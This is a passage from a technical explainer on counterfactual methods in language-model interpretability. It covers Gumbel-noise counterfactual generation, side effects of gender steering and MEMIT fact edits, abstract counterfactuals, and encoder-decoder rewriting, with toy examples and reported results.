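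If the swap must use a single straight direction, the two give different results. The direction (1, 1) gives a word of the right gender in every combination of base and source. M has no such direction, and in the example above no choice of direction makes *reine* more probable than *roi*. The experiment can fail only because the function is limited in this way.

Such swaps do fail in practice. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic, the 1 that passes from one column to the next. Swapping the carry was supposed to change exactly one digit of the answer. In one version of the model, the swap produced the exact counterfactual answer for 3.1% of the problems used for tuning and 1.6% of held-out ones. In another version, it did so for 9.4% and 12.5%.

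This limit makes a failure hard to interpret. The carry might be somewhere else, the search might have missed it, or the model might represent it in a form that no rotation can isolate. Likewise, a failed gender swap in a middle layer would not show that the model did not represent gender there, because the theorems give a reason to expect a straight direction at the last layer but not in earlier ones.

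## What the same sentence would have said

Swapping a vector in a middle layer, changing the prompt and adding a gender vector all change the model's output probabilities. If the model has already written a sentence about a king, the new probabilities don't show what that sentence would have been with a queen, because its wording also depended on a random draw.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2024) worked out how to infer the random draw behind a text and reuse it when running an altered model, so that only the alteration can change the words. Their paper, *Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, later appeared as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*.

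### Choosing a word by adding noise

Their method relies on the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling words. It gives every word in the vocabulary its own random number, adds that number to the word's score, and outputs the word with the highest total. The random numbers, or noise, come from the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a number below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Once the noise is fixed, the scores determine the word.

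The trick gives exactly the softmax probabilities. A word with score s has a total below x with probability exp(−e^(s−x)). If the total for *king* is x, *king* is chosen when every other word's total is below x, which has probability exp(−e^(−x)·S), where S is the sum of e^s over the other words. Multiplying this by the probability density of *king*'s total at x and integrating over x gives e^(s(king)) divided by the sum of e^s over the whole vocabulary.

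If the toy vocabulary contains only *king* and *queen*, the noise affects the output only through D, the noise for *queen* minus the noise for *king*. The chance that D is below a number d is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). After "He", the log-odds of *queen* against *king* are −2, so the output is *queen* only if D is above 2. After "She", the log-odds are 2, so the output is *queen* only if D is above −2.

| Noise difference D | Share of draws | Word after "He" | Word after "She" |
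|---|---|---|---|
| below −2 | 0.119 | king | king |
| between −2 and 2 | 0.762 | king | queen |
| above 2 | 0.119 | queen | queen |

If the model output *king* after "He", D must have been below 2, which covers the first two rows. The counterfactual output after "She" is also *king* only in the first row, so its probability is 0.119/0.881 ≈ 0.135, compared with 0.119 for a fresh sample. If the model output *queen* after "He", D was above 2 and therefore also above −2, so the counterfactual output is certain to be *queen*, compared with a probability of 0.881 for a fresh sample.

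The two cases differ because *king* was expected and *queen* was a surprise. We can infer little about the noise from an expected word, so the counterfactual is close to a fresh sample. A surprising word needs strong noise in its favour, and changing the pronoun to "She" then favours *queen* further. Averaged over the model's possible outputs after "He", the probability of *king* in the counterfactual is 0.881 × 0.135 + 0.119 × 0 = 0.119, which is the model's own probability of *king* after "She". The method therefore preserves the model's probabilities and only determines which original outputs are paired with which counterfactual ones.

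### Inferring the noise from a text

An experimenter who has only the text must infer noise that could have produced it. At each position, the experimenter runs the original model on the text so far to get each word's score, then samples a total (score plus noise) for every word. The observed word's total comes from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Z, the logarithm of the normaliser. Every other word's total comes from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that word's score and cut off at the observed word's total, because the observed word must have the highest. Subtracting the scores from the totals gives the noise. The experimenter then runs the altered model from the start, adds the inferred noise to its scores at each position and takes the word with the highest total.

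Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactuals. But if the experimenter doesn't alter the model, every set reproduces the original text word for word.

One version of the algorithm in the paper gets the first draw wrong. It takes the observed word's noise from the ordinary Gumbel distribution, as if nothing were known about it, although the appendix derives the correct shift. With this shortcut, *king* in the example stays *king* with probability 0.121 instead of 0.135. The error is much larger for unlikely words. If a word's log-odds against a single rival fall from −2 to −3, the word should remain unchanged with probability 0.40, but the shortcut gives 0.07. An experiment that used the shortcut would exaggerate how much an intervention changes a text.

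Someone who controls the sampler can save the model's noise instead of inferring it. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does this for a language model that controls a system, so only the randomness of the outside environment has to be estimated. When the text was written by people, the noise has to be inferred. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses a model as a stand-in for student writers, infers the noise that would have made the model produce their text, and adjusts the strength of that noise to control how closely the new text follows the old.

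In parallel work, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, 2025) change the prompt or an early word but not the model. They ask how a story about Captain Lyra would have gone if its heroine had been Captain Maeve. Replacing "He" with "She" is the same kind of change. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues mostly change the model itself.

### What changes along with gender

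Holding the noise fixed gives a sensitive test for side effects. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues took the first five words of 500 random sentences from English Wikipedia, used GPT2-XL or LLaMA3-8b to continue each for up to 25 tokens, and then generated the counterfactual from an altered model with the same noise. Few of these openings relate to the alterations, so a precise alteration should leave most continuations unchanged.

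The gender alteration used MiMiC, a form of steering that transforms the vectors in one middle layer so that vectors from biographies of men have the same average and covariance as vectors from biographies of women. MEMIT instead rewrites a single fact by changing a small part of the model's weights. One MEMIT edit changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, and another changed the home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand.

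The original and counterfactual texts typically shared about the first 50% of their text with MEMIT, about 30% with steering, and about 24% with instruction tuning, which retrains the whole model to follow instructions. The cosine similarity between the two texts' meanings, measured with another model, was 0.976 and 0.986 for the two fact edits and about 0.87 for gender steering.

Five randomly chosen openings make the contrast plain. In GPT2-XL, each fact edit changed the continuation of one of the five, while gender steering changed all five. The changes had nothing to do with gender. In LLaMA3, steering towards female moved a species of moth from Sri Lanka to New Guinea. (The fact edits were not harmless either. After the koala edit, GPT2-XL moved the same moth from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy.)

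Some of the damage builds up because, once one word differs, the altered model continues from a different text and later words drift further. If the percentages count only the 25-token continuation, a constant 9% chance of a change at each token would be enough to produce a typical shared opening of 30%, and a 5% chance would produce 50%. The noise is also tied to positions, not phrases, so one inserted word misaligns everything after it. Suppose the original was "She is the queen" and the altered model writes "She is now" instead. The next word should be *the*, but the noise at that position is what helped select *queen* in the original.

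### Professors who change subject

A second experiment used texts where gender matters. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned LLaMA3 the first eight tokens of 500 biographies of male professors, then steered it towards female with the noise held fixed. All the original continuations had male pronouns. Of the counterfactual continuations, 52.2% had only female pronouns, 23.2% kept the male ones, 16.6% mixed the two and 7.6% had none.

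The cleanest example changes only the pronouns and keeps a chemist's university, degree and graduation year, though it leaves one pronoun unchanged and produces "She received his B.S. in chemistry". In other cases the academic field changed too. Kyle Thompson taught marketing, entrepreneurship and management in the original, and early childhood education and child development in the counterfactual. For Jeffrey Stanton, statistical genetics at a medical centre became educational technology at a school of education.

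Snæbjarnarson and colleagues offer two explanations. The steering may carry stereotypes, because they fitted it to real biographies of men and women who differed in more than gender. Or the steering may change only the pronoun, and the other changes follow from the model's ordinary predictions about a "she". Word order helps to separate these explanations. Thompson's new subjects come after "she", so either explanation could account for them. Stanton's new workplace comes before the first pronoun, so the steering must have changed it directly.

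They also list the words whose probability rose or fell most. *Clinical*, *psychology* and *literature* rose, while *complex*, *novel* and *biostatistics* fell. They read this as a sign of bias, but *Illinois* and *Texas* also rose, and *Michigan* and *between* also fell. A list this noisy can't support much of a conclusion, and the individual biographies are better evidence.

### Other kinds of noise give other answers

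All these results assume Gumbel noise, and the model's probabilities can't confirm that assumption. With two words the assumption hardly matters, because any sampler in which raising the odds of *queen* never turns a *queen* into a *king* gives the same 0.135 and the same certainty. With four words, the answers depend on which sampler is assumed.

The table compares what four samplers would have output after "She" on the draw that gave *roi* after "He". In each context, the four samplers have the same word probabilities as one another. Two of them draw a single random number between 0 and 1. They divide that range into one interval per word, each as long as the word's probability, and output the word whose interval contains the number.

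| Sampler | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gumbel number for each word | 0 | 0.762 | 0.135 | 0.103 |
| One number for gender, another for language | 0 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.865 |
| A single number, words in the order king, queen, roi, reine | 0 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.865 |
| A single number, words in the order king, roi, queen, reine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh sample, for comparison | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.105 |

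The usual objection to single-number samplers is that their output depends on the order of the vocabulary, which should not matter. Here, reordering it changes the answer from mostly *reine* to always *queen*. Sampling with Gumbel noise doesn't depend on the order, and it satisfies counterfactual stability, which means the output can change only to a word whose probability the intervention multiplied by a larger factor than the original word's. *King* therefore never replaces *roi*, because the swap lowers both probabilities by the same factor.

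Snæbjarnarson and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel noise is not the only choice with this property. Their stronger argument is that if a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to every word's score and picks the word with the highest total, then with more than two words only Gumbel noise gives the softmax probabilities. This justifies Gumbel noise for anyone who accepts this kind of sampler, but the sampler with separate numbers for gender and language is of a different kind, and the probabilities don't rule it out.

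The first row of the table is also disappointing for our purposes. The counterfactual partner of *roi* is *reine*, but Gumbel noise gives *reine* only 0.103, about the same as a fresh sample. Each word has its own noise, so strong noise for *roi* does not favor other French words, and the fact that the original was French is lost when the word changes.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to the whole approach. On this view, an idealised language model is inherently random, so there is no hidden noise to hold fixed. We find what the model would have output after "She" by running it after "She", regardless of the original output. In the two-word example, the probability of *king* is then 0.119. Beckers argues that the Gumbel method answers a narrower question: what the output might have been if the prompt had differed *and* the output had stayed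 close to the original. Requiring closeness is unhelpful for explaining an output, since a good explanation finds a small change to the prompt that makes a large difference.

Closeness is useful, however, for measuring side effects. Two fresh continuations of the same opening would usually differ even if nobody had altered the model, and sharing the noise removes that difference. The objection does affect how we should read figures such as a shared opening of 30%. We can use such figures to rank interventions against one another, but a different way of sharing the noise could give a different percentage.

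### Holding the meaning fixed instead of the words

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, start from the same weakness that *roi* exposes. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Holding the noise for the token "2" fixed makes the model more likely to confront the lion, although its original choice was cautious.

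Their remedy is to give each output a label, such as cautious or courageous. The method infers what noise would have produced the observed label and uses that noise to find the label in the counterfactual situation. It then picks among the model's possible outputs there, weighting each by how likely it is to have that label. The experimenter doesn't need access to the model's internals, but the method takes a lot of computation because it requires many samples.

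In the toy model, let the label be the language. *Roi* is French, and changing "He" to "She" doesn't affect the odds of French, so with Gumbel noise on the label the counterfactual is French too. Among the French words after "She", *reine* has a probability of 0.881 and *roi* 0.119. Noise on the label therefore produces the intended partner, *reine*, much more often than noise on words does (0.103), but it redraws everything outside the label. *Roi* stays *roi* with probability 0.119, the same as if gender were drawn anew, because the method discards what the original word revealed about gender.

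Pona and colleagues repeated the gender steering of GPT2-XL on 250 biographies, with profession as the label, assigned by a classifier trained on 28 professions. In a second version, a language model sorted the texts into topics it generated itself.

| Measure | Label | Abstract counterfactuals | Noise on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable label changed | profession | 4% | 40% |
| Most probable label changed | topic | 12% | 38% |
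| Original label became more probable than in a fresh sample | profession | 98% | 59% |
| Original label became more probable than in a fresh sample | topic | 98% | 73% |

The drop from 40% to 4% is not very surprising, because the method holds the profession fixed and the score measures whether it stayed fixed. Two other results are more informative. The share of counterfactuals with female pronouns was similar for both methods, so keeping the profession did not undo the change of gender. And when Pona and colleagues drew several counterfactuals for the same biography, those from their method were more alike than the other method's in 78% of cases.

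One biography in the study describes a reporter from New Jersey. Adding noise to the words turned him into a woman with a law degree, and the classifier labelled her an attorney. The abstract method preserved only his profession, producing a different journalist, a Ms. Williams who had reported from "eight continents".

We have to choose the label to suit the question. To see what a biography would look like with only the gender changed, we should hold the profession fixed. But if we want to know whether the model represents professors differently by gender, holding the profession fixed would hide the relevant result, the change of subject from marketing to early childhood education. For *king* and *queen*, the label "monarch" would stop the counterfactual of a king from becoming a woman who is only a wife or a lady.

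### Rewriting a text from a changed vector

Another approach drops the random draw and edits the text directly. An encoder turns the whole text into one vector, the experimenter changes the gender in that vector, and a decoder turns the result back into words. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, and in *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) replaced the editing step. The encoder and decoder can rewrite a text from any source, so the result no longer shows what the model that wrote the text would have written instead.

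Saillenfest's method learns one map from the vectors of texts about men to a standard bell-shaped distribution, and another map for texts about women. To change a text about a man, it applies the first map forwards and the second backwards. For example, suppose the gender number averages −1 among texts about men, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 among texts about women, with a standard deviation of 1. A text about a man with the value −0.5 is one standard deviation above the men's average, so it moves to one standard deviation above the women's average, which is 2. Adding the difference between the averages would give 1.5.

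For bell-shaped distributions like these, the method does the same thing as MiMiC, which matches averages and spreads. For other shapes, it differs from MiMiC by rotating the space and adjusting one coordinate at a time, over several rounds.

Saillenfest tested it on 628 short biographies. A fixed set of rules swapped the gender words in each one to produce a reference text. The table gives the share of gender words in the output that had the intended gender, and the BLEU score, which measures how closely the output's word sequences match the reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

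| Method | Gender words correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of the reference text itself, decoded | 98% | 78.7 |
| Adding the difference between averages | 46% | 61.0 |
| Matching averages and spreads | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation to MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |

The top row shows how much the decoder loses by itself. Saillenfest argues that the two simpler methods score well on overlap because they barely change anything, and this is partly right. The reference differs from the original in only a few words, so an unchanged text scores high, and the simpler methods get a third or more of the gender words wrong. One of them produced "He received her BA". But the top row also shows that a text can have nearly all its gender words right and still score 78.7, so changing gender properly doesn't have to lower the score to 33.

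The low score reflects real losses. In the same biography, MUtE wrote "She received her BA", moved the college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina, and replaced the University of South Carolina with an invented university in Pennsylvania. Like the steered biographies of professors, the new text has the right pronoun but gets other facts wrong. MUtE also works on one concept with a fixed set of values, so an experimenter can't set it to change the gender and keep the college.
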